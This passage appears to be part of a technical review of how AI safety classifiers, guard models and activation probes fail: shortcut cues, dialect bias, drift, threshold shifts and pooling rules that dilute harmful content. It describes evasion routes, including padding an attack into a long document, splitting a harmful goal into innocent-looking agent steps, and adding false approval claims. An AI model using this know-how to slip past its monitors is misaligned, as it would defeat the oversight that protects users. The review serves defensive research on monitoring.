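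Guard models can also learn a shortcut, treating an apology as a sign of safety. Developers often build their training sets from the answers of chatbots that already refuse most harmful requests. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) audited two such sets and found that, among answers to harmful prompts, refusal wording appeared almost exclusively in those labelled "unharmful". In tests on nine guard models from six families, added refusal wording had a larger effect the more completely it expressed a refusal, and the effect persisted wherever the wording appeared in the answer. The shortcut is a problem because a chatbot can apologise and then give the harmful answer anyway.

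Comparisons between answers, the kind of data used to train reward models, contain similar patterns. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts and testing whether they are causal, lists 61 statistically significant patterns for one group of safety comparisons. Answers with apologetic words had about 25 times the odds of being chosen.

### Probes that recognised the phrasing

The most direct way to test what a safety classifier has learned is to change the cue and the harm separately. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security*, using probes on open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe used the model's internal state at the last token of a prompt to classify the prompt as malicious or benign. The team trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one set of ordinary prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts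 from the same two sets.

Probes trained on one collection of harmful questions performed much worse on new collections, catching between 0% and 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. On the original data, a naive Bayes classifier that saw only words and short word sequences had done nearly as well as the probes, with accuracy mostly above 95%, so high accuracy there did not require detecting harm itself.

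Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless versions. The table gives the share of AdvBench prompts that each probe classified correctly. The correct label is "malicious" for the first row and "benign" for the other two.

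| Version of the prompt | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmless words, same phrasing | 24.4% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| Harmless words, new phrasing | 82.7% | 96.0% | 99.8% |

Across four datasets, the probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions that kept the original phrasing. They were reacting largely to the way people write harmful requests. They also reacted to single words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

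The models themselves did much better. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four of the original datasets. The models contained the information needed to judge safety, but the training data didn't require the probes to use it. Each probe was trained on one source of harmful prompts and one source of harmless ones, with at most 500 examples from each, so phrasing was almost enough to tell them apart. The result is therefore weaker evidence against probes in general than the paper's title suggests. Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests, which matched the performance of a full language model, show that the method can work.

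Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold. A probe that catches none of the HarmBench prompts may still score them higher than harmless ones, just not high enough to cross the threshold. Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so their results don't show whether the probe has lost the ranking or its scores have only shifted, two problems that need different fixes.

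### Identity terms and dialect

Shortcut learning appeared in content moderation years before guard models existed. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service that scores text for toxicity. In 2018 Dixon and colleagues published Jigsaw's own finding that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that toxicity classifiers over-flagged African American English. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recount both findings in *Bye Bye Perspective API*.

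The two findings look alike but may have different causes. Nobody would label "I am a gay man" an insult, so the classifier is at fault there. With dialect, the annotators may themselves have marked ordinary phrases as rude, in which case the classifier accurately learned their mistaken labels. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check this for Perspective because Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were.

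Jigsaw ran a public competition on the identity problem, and researchers built test sets around harmless mentions of groups. Later audits still found Perspective over-flagging LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves) while missing hate speech that contained no obvious slur. Scores also varied by language. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

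The problem persists in language models. In Hu's benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a sentence whose writer described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B did not flag a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The four dedicated guards that Hu tested had fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models, but Hu didn't break the errors down by group or dialect, so the bias could remain despite the better average.

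Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four guard or moderation models and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. They measured agreement with the annotators' majority by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs and was negative for nearly every system on the n-word. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, both with definitions added to the prompt.

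WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers built it for requests to chatbots, so free-standing posts are a hard test for it, but platforms do consider such guards as replacements for Perspective. Some of the disagreement arises not from a shortcut but because the annotators had instructions to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the classifiers got only the text. As with the message about the bus, better training can't supply a fact about the people involved.

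Dialect affects reward models too. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language texts, and frequently gave them lower rewards than their counterparts. Training a chatbot on such rewards encourages it to avoid the dialect. The dialect's scarcity in training data makes this worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, and that the filters used to clean those datasets remove it disproportionately.

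### A different kind of harm

A guard can also be accurate on the harms its developers had in mind and poor on others. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model for harmful content, as a check on AI agents' actions. Ray assembled one test set of 60 agent actions, some of which broke policies on matters such as payments and personal data. The other test set came from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, and contained 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might plant.

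| Test set | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ray's own agent actions | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| AgentDojo | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The miss rate tripled while the false positive rate barely moved, so an operator who watched only for complaints about blocked work would not have noticed the change. With 35 attacks, the second miss rate is imprecise (a 95% interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.62), but the drop in detection is consistent with Llama Guard's categories, which cover content such as violence and hate. A planted instruction to send an email or move money is harmful because of who gave it, and contains neither.

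That also means the comparison isn't purely between harm types. The AgentDojo items were bare instructions, without the history that would show where each came from. In a separate test, Ray gave general-purpose models pairs of identical actions and changed only whether the instruction behind them came from the user or from untrusted output. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score 97% of the time, counting ties as half, and a 3-billion-parameter model did so 56% of the time. Ray didn't run this test on Llama Guard, so it isn't known how much of its miss rate came from the missing history.

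Other results for the same guard are consistent with this. In *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025), Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 90 on one dataset and 0 on another. It did well on openly toxic text and badly on stereotypes. Hu found that Google's ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four kinds of harm, missed half of the harmful items overall and most of those in BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories. Guards with different policies also disagree. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured a kappa of only 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. The same paper also audited four filters for cleaning training data. Among sentences that none of the filters flagged, 69% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts were for intellectual property or privacy, which the filters don't cover.

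In biology, classifiers have both relied on misleading cues and transferred poorly to new data. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six open guard models on 33 requests with hidden biosecurity risks and 40 routine research tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but refused 55% of the routine tasks. The routine tasks that the guards refused most often all named a recognisable disease or hazard, such as a genome toolkit for *Salmonella* or an Ebola diagnostic. Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to actual threats. It caught most threats under "code interpreter abuse", apparently because the requests contained scripts or sequence files. Those flags count as correct in the totals, but the model would probably not raise them if the same requests were written in plain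 prose.

Mistral's Shieldstral gives a score from 0 to 1, so LatchBio could try every threshold. None helped, because the AUROC was 0.41, which with 73 items is compatible with either chance or a reversed ranking. LatchBio concedes that most of these guards were not built for such tasks, and the long genetic sequences in the inputs may also have hurt their performance.

### Drift after deployment

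A classifier that passes every test at launch can become less accurate as users invent new slang or attackers change their methods. A probe can also become less accurate when the developer updates the language model whose activations it takes as input. The probe's weights correspond to particular directions in those activations, and a direction may not represent the same thing after the update.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. They turned 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They trained a simple linear classifier on these, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments without retraining the classifier. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. Mean confidence, the average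 probability the classifier gave to its own verdicts, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 (14%). The classifier gave 72% of its wrong verdicts with confidence above 0.8.

Confidence can stay the same despite drift because it depends on how far an item lies from the dividing line, whichever side it is on. If a comment has log-odds of 2, the classifier labels it toxic with a confidence of 0.88. If drift subtracts 4, the log-odds become −2, and the classifier labels the comment harmless with the same confidence, so an operator who watches average confidence sees no change.

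The experiment provides much less evidence about how often real updates do this. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as a rotation of about one degree, at a magnitude of 0.02. But they added noise of that size to each of the 896 coordinates of an embedding whose total length is 1. The combined noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which turns the embedding by roughly 31 degrees, a large change. The noise was also independent for every comment, whereas a model update changes all embeddings by the same rule, which a retrained classifier could learn. In another variant, they added one fixed vector to every embedding. With a linear classifier, this moves all log-odds by nearly the same amount and should leave the ranking almost intact, so the reported AUROC near 0.5 is hard to explain. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and list the size of real drift as an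 open question.

Their finding that instruction-tuned models are harder to monitor is also uncertain, because model size could explain the difference. The tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the untuned one had 0.6 billion.

### When the scores move and the threshold doesn't

Drift need not damage the ranking to do harm. Suppose a classifier's log-odds follow a bell curve centred on −3 for harmless messages and on 1.5 for threats, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. The threshold is a score of 0.5, which means log-odds of 0. A new version then adds 1.5 to the log-odds of every message, or subtracts 1.5. Among a million messages with 1,000 threats, the results are:

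| | Original | All scores higher | All scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| False positive rate | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| Miss rate | 15.9% | 2.3% | 50% |
| Threats caught | 841 | 977 | 500 |
| False flags | 22,727 | 158,497 | 1,349 |

The messages are ranked in the same order in all three columns, so AUROC is identical, but the same threshold gives different error rates in each. The last column is the dangerous one, because its most visible effect is a 94% drop in false flags, so users complain less and reviewers have less to do while half the threats get through. In the middle column, moving the threshold to 0.82 would restore the original error rates exactly.

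Chance and Chang edited the instructions of ShieldGemma, which takes its policy as text, by adding a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this gain to the general fall in scores, which corrected a tendency to over-flag, rather than to better interpretation of the posts. The two averages did end up slightly further apart, so the edit may also have helped the model a little in distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory use. However, it raised the risk of missing real abuse.

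### Perspective's silent updates

In that case, the people who changed the classifier also measured the effect. Perspective's users usually could not do this. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But it offered no way to keep using an old version, and it announced updates only in a discussion group that, by its own account, could not cover all of them.

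Researchers had meanwhile begun using the service to measure toxicity. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text, included Perspective's scores. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) scored the same prompts again with a later version of Perspective. According to a summary by Hartmann and colleagues, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a large public benchmark.

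The newer scores were not comparable with the old ones, though they may well have been better. If a team scored its new, supposedly safer model with the current version and copied a rival's figure from an earlier paper, it could report an improvement that came entirely from Jigsaw's update.

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and after that nobody will be able to use it to rescore an old dataset or check a published figure. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed record, which will help with historical comparisons but can't be used to score new texts. They don't think the obvious successors solve the problem. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but the model behind the name developers use, "omni-moderation-latest", may change.

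### What the remedies leave unsolved

Recalibration is the easiest repair, and it works when the scores still rank inputs well. Hu's temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it would change none of the decisions in the table above. Correcting a uniform shift requires adding a constant or changing the threshold. Neither helps with Shieldstral's biology scores, or with any probe that no longer ranks inputs well.

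Choosing the new threshold also requires newly labelled messages, and violations are rare. If one message in a thousand is a violation, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten. An operator without labels could instead set the threshold to flag the same share of traffic as before. In the example this recovers the old rule exactly, but if the real number of threats has doubled, the flagged share will not show the increase.

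Ray used conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the scores of known violations so that the expected miss rate stays below a target. This guarantee holds only if new violations statistically resemble the known ones. Half of the 35 AgentDojo attacks were available for setting the threshold. That was too few for a 5% target, so the method blocked everything for all 23 models tested. With a 10% target, the threshold for Gemma-2-9B was so low that it blocked 78% of harmless tasks. New attacks may also differ from the known ones. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, adding a short claim that an administrator had approved the action clearly raised the miss rate for 8 of 11 models, by 20 to 60 percentage points.

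Testing on held-out sources means keeping whole datasets out of training, instead of a random fifth of each. A random split puts the same shortcut in both the training and test data, so Wang and colleagues' probes could score above 98% and then catch almost nothing on other sources. Holding out whole sources is the better test, but it measures the problem without fixing it, and it covers only the sources somebody thought to hold out. DonkeyRail's threshold, set on one group of legitimate emails, already worked less well when the request templates changed.

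More varied training data directly reduces a classifier's reliance on misleading cues. In the naive Bayes example, enough harmless messages about killing dragons would lower the weight of "kill" from 3.4 to 0.4. The developer has to know about the cue first, though, and *UNMASK*'s 61 patterns come from a single group of comparisons. Removing one cue also doesn't stop the classifier from relying on another. Harmful examples without the usual vocabulary are harder to collect than harmless examples with it, because someone has to recognise the harm without those words. Varied data on hate speech also won't teach a guard to detect planted payment instructions.

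To handle drift, Sahoo and colleagues recommend treating a probe as part of one model version, and retraining and testing it on labelled data at every update. This is sound advice even if their simulation exaggerates the danger. It is easier to follow with guards that have public weights, because the operator decides when the model changes. Operators still need to keep records, because adding one sentence to the policy shifts the scores of a guard like ShieldGemma, and Hartmann and colleagues observe that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

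## Combining scores across the parts of a text or conversation

Even when a good detector gives a harmful passage a high score, the text containing it can still pass. This is because many systems score a long text in parts, which may be tokens, chunks of a few hundred tokens or whole messages, and then combine the scores into a single number. Researchers call this last step pooling.

### What the mean loses and what the maximum costs

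Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens. Fifty of them, in one passage, ask for help with a cyberattack, and the detector gives each of these a score of 0.98. Every other token gets 0.02. The detector has made no mistakes, but the mean score is

(50 × 0.98 + 9,950 × 0.02) / 10,000 = 0.025

and with a threshold of 0.5 the text passes. This is dilution, the fall in a pooled score when harmless material surrounds a harmful part. On its own the passage has a mean of 0.98. Each harmless token lowers the mean a little, and the 51st takes it below 0.5. An attacker doesn't need any skill for this, only a long document to paste in. Many probes average log-odds instead of scores, which makes no real difference here (the result is 0.021).

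Lowering the threshold enough to catch the attack could also flag harmless texts. A threshold of 0.022 would separate the attack from a text with no harmful tokens, which would average 0.02. But the averages of harmless texts differ from one another by far more than that. A textbook on network security might average 0.03, which is higher than the attack.

The maximum doesn't have this problem. It is 0.98 for the example text and would still be 0.98 if the text were a hundred times longer. The trouble is that one mistake anywhere in a harmless text now flags the whole text. If a text has 1,000 harmless segments, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is

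1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%

If a detector has a false positive rate of 0.1% per segment and its errors are independent, the chance of falsely flagging at least one segment is about 1% for a text of ten segments and 9.5% for a text of 100. To keep that chance at 1% for a text of 1,000 segments, the detector would need a false positive rate of 0.001% per segment, a hundred times lower.

Assuming that errors are independent usually overstates the share of harmless texts that get flagged. False flags tend to cluster in certain texts, for example with dozens in a security manual and none in a novel, so the same number of mistakes affects fewer texts. If the classifier were either right on every segment of a text or wrong on every segment, it would flag only 0.1% of harmless texts. Real systems fall between this case and full independence.

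Software that reviews contracts reads documents written by the other side, who could plant instructions for it in the text. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran eleven prompt-injection guards on 683 commercial contracts and 510 from a public collection, before planting anything in them. Most of the guards scored chunks of 512 tokens, and a single chunk scoring 0.5 or above was enough to flag the contract. One guard flagged no contracts, but it also couldn't detect attacks. Two others flagged more than 90% of the 683 contracts and all of the 510.

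Those two guards flag nearly any piece of contract text longer than about 24 tokens, so no pooling rule would have prevented their false positives. The result for another guard, ProtectAI v2, fits the arithmetic above more closely. It flagged 61% of the first collection, where the median contract had 13 chunks. If errors are independent, a guard that wrongly flags 7% of chunks would flag 61% of 13-chunk contracts.

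Taking the maximum can also produce few false alarms. Heimann and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose language model, to do the same job chunk by chunk. It flagged none of the 1,193 contracts (roughly 20,000 chunks in total), and it always scored a contract with a planted instruction above the original version. "Flag the text if any part scores high" is a reasonable rule for a detector that is almost never wrong about a part, but few cheap detectors are that accurate.

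*TRACE* (2026) compared two detectors that score a chatbot's answer while the chatbot is still writing it. On one test set, most of each detector's false positives were among the longest fifth of the harmless answers. This pattern isn't visible in an overall false positive rate, and a user who mostly asks for long answers will see false alarms far more often than the overall rate.

### Rules between the mean and the maximum

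The table lists several compromises that developers have tried, where sᵢ is the score of part i and n is the number of parts. The third column applies each rule to the 10,000-token text.

| Rule | Pooled score | Example text | Where harm should lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.025 | Throughout the text |
| Maximum | largest sᵢ | 0.98 | In any one part |
| Exponential moving average | largest eᵢ, where eᵢ = αsᵢ + (1 − α)eᵢ₋₁ and e₀ = 0 | 0.98 (α = 0.5) | In a few neighbouring parts |
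| Attention-weighted | Σ aᵢsᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σ exp(qⱼ) | 0.21 (see below) | In parts that the learned weights pick out |
| Rolling window | largest mean of any w neighbouring scores | 0.98 (w = 10) | In a passage about as long as the window, or longer |

The exponential moving average gives each new score a weight of α, and the influence of older scores fades over time. With α at 0.5, that influence fades very fast. One token scoring 0.98 among tokens scoring 0.02 raises the average to 0.50, and two in a row raise it to 0.74, so in practice the rule is close to taking the maximum. With α at 0.1, the average passes 0.5 only after seven such tokens in a row.

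Attention weighting uses a second learned number, qᵢ, for how relevant each part is. The weights always add up to 1, so every harmless part takes some weight away from the harmful ones, however small its share. The figure of 0.21 is based on giving each harmful token 50 times the weight of a harmless one. The same weights would give 0.72, a clear detection, in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.023 in a text of 900,000 tokens. Attention weighting therefore delays dilution but doesn't prevent it, unless the weights are extremely lopsided.

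A rolling-window rule averages the scores in each short stretch of tokens and takes the highest average. One token wrongly given a high score raises the average of a ten-token window to only 0.12, so isolated mistakes that would trigger a maximum-score rule don't trigger this one. The rule would also miss the attack if the 50 harmful tokens were 200 tokens apart, because no window would contain more than one.

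### Google DeepMind's test with very long prompts

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these rules in a study of probes that detect cyberattack requests. They trained nearly all the probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They also set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on long ones.

Each long attack combined public code repositories on a related subject with a harmful request, placed at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Harmless long prompts used ordinary coding requests in a similar way and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each type of probe was trained from 100 random starting points, and the version with the lowest error on the validation data was kept.

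| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving-average probe | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, switched to maxima for testing | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
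| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The mean probe found most of the short attacks and almost none of the long ones, and the attention probe did little better. Both had very low false positive rates on long prompts, but only because they flagged hardly any long prompts. The rules based on maxima flag too many of them. For its further experiments, the team chose the rolling-window probe, which combines windows of ten tokens with attention weights inside each window.

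A probe's accuracy depends on its training as well as its formula. A probe that used maxima in both training and testing missed 0.4% of long attacks and flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, far fewer than the 44% in the table. But a larger version, which adds up 20 separate maxima, flagged 82%. The ordinary attention probe worked well after training on long prompts, presumably because its weights then discounted source code more heavily. This training fixed its dilution problem but cost 22 times as much.

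Much of this doesn't show up in the study's summary figure, a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. By that measure, the attention probe (3.5%) does better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (3.7%), and the mean probe (6.2%) does better than the moving-average probe (8.6%). Someone choosing a probe by this figure could easily pick one that misses nearly every long attack.

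The test favours the rolling window in two ways. Each long attack is a short request next to a lot of unrelated code, which is the kind of input the window handles well. The thresholds also came from short prompts, so the published error rates don't show how much a separate threshold for long prompts would have helped the mean probe.

Conversations were harder to classify than long prompts. The team generated conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns, along with harmless conversations about security. The mean probe missed 63% of the malicious conversations. The moving-average probe missed only 5% but flagged 75% of the harmless ones. The rolling-window probe, which had nearly solved the problem of long prompts, missed 26% of the malicious conversations and flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

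### Anthropic's probes and the search for steadier evidence

DeepMind took the moving-average probe from Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which described probes for requests about biological weapons. The researchers trained a linear probe on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, using the mean of each prompt's activations. In testing, they either used the mean again or scored every token and took the highest moving average of the scores, with α set to 0.5.

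The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier Cunningham and colleagues tried, a language model that needs 0.6% as much computation as the model it protects. The moving-average probe adds almost no computation, and it did about as well as a classifier that needs between 2% and 9%. Since the two probes have the same training, the difference must come from how they combine tokens. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the mean probe's worse performance to dilution, because the dangerous content can be a very small fraction of a prompt.

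The Anthropic team's measure covers false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, so it penalises false alarms. But DeepMind's prompts are nearly a million tokens long, which gives a moving average far more chances to raise a false alarm. The 13.6% false positive rate there is what one would expect from a rule that a stray token or two can trigger, so the two results are compatible. The Anthropic team also didn't test the probes against attackers who knew about them. It used prompts from human attackers who had been trying to get past other classifiers.

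*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several Anthropic researchers, describes an attempt to reduce such false alarms. Biologists and chemists use the same words as people who want to make weapons, and a few of those words can decide the result if the overall score is close to the highest score of any token. The paper's probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and then averages the eight highest windows. Training also penalises uneven scores within harmless exchanges, but not within harmful ones, where the evidence may well be in several separate places.

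At a false positive rate of 1%, the new probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes. The gains in chemistry were smaller. The team's main measure, an AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates, was 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points higher than for the closest earlier method, and for one of the three models the gain was about as large as the variation between training runs. He and colleagues acknowledge that long professional conversations full of technical terms still cause false alarms.

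The probe is meant to reach a verdict only when several windows support it. In the calculation for 1,000 harmless segments, requiring two flagged segments instead of one would cut the share of flagged texts from 63% to 26%, and requiring three would cut it to 8%. A text with only one harmful segment would then always pass. The published formula is less strict, though, because its windows move forward one token at a time and may overlap. A single run of 23 tokens can supply all eight required windows, and one token with a very high score lies in 16 windows. Averaging within each window probably does more to suppress stray tokens than requiring eight windows.

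Taking the maximum score across tokens can make a probe worse at ranking texts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took probes fitted to the last token of a text and applied them to every token. Taking the maximum lowered AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 for a probe that detects true statements. Taking the mean did not lower it for a sentiment probe, perhaps because film reviews convey opinion throughout. Because the probes were fitted to the last token, these results are weak evidence about probes trained with the maximum.

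Pooling also affects what a detector can learn. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, study detectors of false statements in language models' answers. The size of a training adjustment depends on the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to the detector's weights. If only s of an answer's T tokens carry any signal, the squared gradient is larger with the maximum than with the mean, by a factor that grows at least as fast as (T/s)². For two tokens in 100, (T/s)² is 2,500, and the bound holds up to a constant. The proof assumes that the other tokens contribute exactly nothing, which is too simple for real text. In experiments on short answers, though, the maximum beat the mean in all twelve comparisons.

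### Dilution without an explicit average

A detector that scores a whole chunk at once can still miss a small part of it. Heimann and colleagues scored the same planted instructions alone and inside a 512-token chunk of a contract. An older guard, ProtectAI v1, flagged three of the four most openly worded instructions when they stood alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. Another guard, PIGuard, flagged all four alone and 54% of the contracts that contained them. Taking the maximum score over chunks can't fix this, because the chunk that contains the instruction already scores too low.

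Smaller chunks would reduce this kind of dilution but would give the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. Small chunks can also be unlike anything in the guard's training data. When the same team fed guards fragments of harmless contracts, one guard's flag rate was 37 percentage points higher for 64-token fragments than for 96-token fragments.

Dilution also affects language models that take the whole text as input. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three open models numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Recall fell as the lists grew. Precision fell too, but it would have fallen anyway because harmful sentences became rarer.

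The models could still estimate roughly how many sentences were harmful, but they could no longer reliably identify which ones. Harmful sentences at the beginning of a list were generally the easiest to find. Asking about one sentence at a time gave much higher recall, but the models then flagged far too many sentences. Llama 3, for instance, labelled 71% of the sentences in one dataset hateful when the true share was 38%.

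These were random, unrelated sentences, and the models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and are now old. Better models seem to be less affected. In DeepMind's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed no more long attacks than short ones, while the cheaper Flash Lite missed five times as many.

Length can also cause errors unrelated to dilution. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied a guard that compares a language model's internal state at the last token of a prompt with the states for 100 labelled examples. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, its AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts was 0.554 with short examples and 0.722 with long ones. A model's internal state changes with text length, so a long prompt resembled none of the short examples, whatever it was about.

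Ronchetti then had the guard read the state at every 256th token. Averaging the two highest scores raised the AUROC to 0.828, while using only the highest score gave 0.815. This gain may not come from finding a small harmful passage in a long prompt. A second detector ranked these prompts well when given only the first, only the middle or only the last chunk, so the harmful subject usually ran through the whole text.

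### When no part is harmful alone

Sometimes the harm lies only in how the parts fit together, and no single part deserves a high score. Everything up to this point applies only when at least one part does.

Suppose an AI agent at a clinic receives two instructions. The first is to open either Anna's or Ben's medical file, and the second is to send it to either Anna or Ben. Sending either patient their own file is fine, but sending one patient the other's file is a serious breach of privacy.

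| | "Send it to Anna" | "Send it to Ben" |
|---|---|---|
| "Open Anna's file" | harmless | harmful |
| "Open Ben's file" | harmful | harmless |

A guard that scores each instruction separately has no basis for scoring one higher than another. If it gives every instruction 0.05, every pair of instructions produces the same two scores, so no rule that uses only those scores can tell the pairs apart.

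Giving the instructions different scores wouldn't make the usual rules work either. Under the maximum, an instruction that scores high enough to flag a harmful pair will also flag a harmless pair, because each instruction appears in one harmful pair and one harmless pair. The mean fails because the two harmful pairs contain the same four instructions as the two harmless pairs, so the harmful pairs' means add up to the same total as the harmless pairs' means. The harmful pairs therefore can't both be above the threshold while the harmless pairs are both below it. A more complicated rule could use four distinct scores to identify the instructions and look up the forbidden combinations, but this would be an indirect way of checking the text itself.

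The mean works better than the maximum in a milder version of the problem. Suppose copying customer records and uploading a folder to an outside server each score 0.4, and a routine alternative to either step scores 0.1. The mean is 0.4 when both suspicious steps occur and 0.25 when only one does, so a threshold of 0.3 flags only the combination. The maximum is 0.4 whether one or both occur, so it can't separate these cases.

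A detector that reads the instructions together can compare the two names directly. Probes on a language model already do this to some extent, even though they score one token at a time, because the model's internal state at each token depends on all the tokens before it. The state at "send it to Ben" can therefore reflect whose file is open. This may be how the moving-average probe caught most of DeepMind's escalating conversations. Fujikawa and Sato's detector instead takes the maximum of each internal feature across tokens before computing a score, so the score can combine features from different tokens.

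Timing matters too, because a state can reflect only what came before it. Ronchetti also tested the guard on judging whether an answer at the very end of the input agreed with a source passage. Reading every 256th token, which had helped with harmful prompts, lowered AUROC on long inputs from 0.607 to 0.562. The confidence intervals overlap, so the drop may be partly chance, but an obvious reason for it is that most of the added scores came from before the model had seen the answer.

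### AgentHazard and guards for whole sequences

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around harm of this kind, with 2,653 tasks for AI agents that operate a computer. Each task has a harmful goal, such as stealing data or installing a back door, divided into steps that look like ordinary debugging or maintenance. The team gave four guard models a description of the first step, then of the first two steps together, and so on up to the whole sequence.

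| Guard model | First step flagged | First three steps flagged | Whole sequence flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.1% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 2.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 1.4% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.9% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

No guard flagged more than 5% of first steps, and the best flagged 27% of whole sequences. Making Qwen3Guard 13 times larger did not improve it, and Feng and colleagues suspect that its training data is the reason. Guards of this kind learn mostly from single prompts and short conversations. *PASTABench* (2026), another benchmark for agents, also notes that existing guards typically judge each decision independently, which makes cumulative risk hard to detect.

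The rise from 4% to 27% could have causes other than joint reading. A longer text gives a guard more chances to react to a suspicious word, so harmless maintenance jobs of the same length might also have set off more flags. The published results include no false positive rate that would show whether this happened. Some first steps are also less innocent than the design suggests, because one of the benchmark's ten attack strategies is simply to state the harmful goal. When an agent based on one of the Qwen models carried out the tasks, a judge that was given the goal already found harm in 23% to 34% of runs after the first round, depending on the software around the model. The guards were given only the task descriptions, which made harm harder for them to detect than for the judge.

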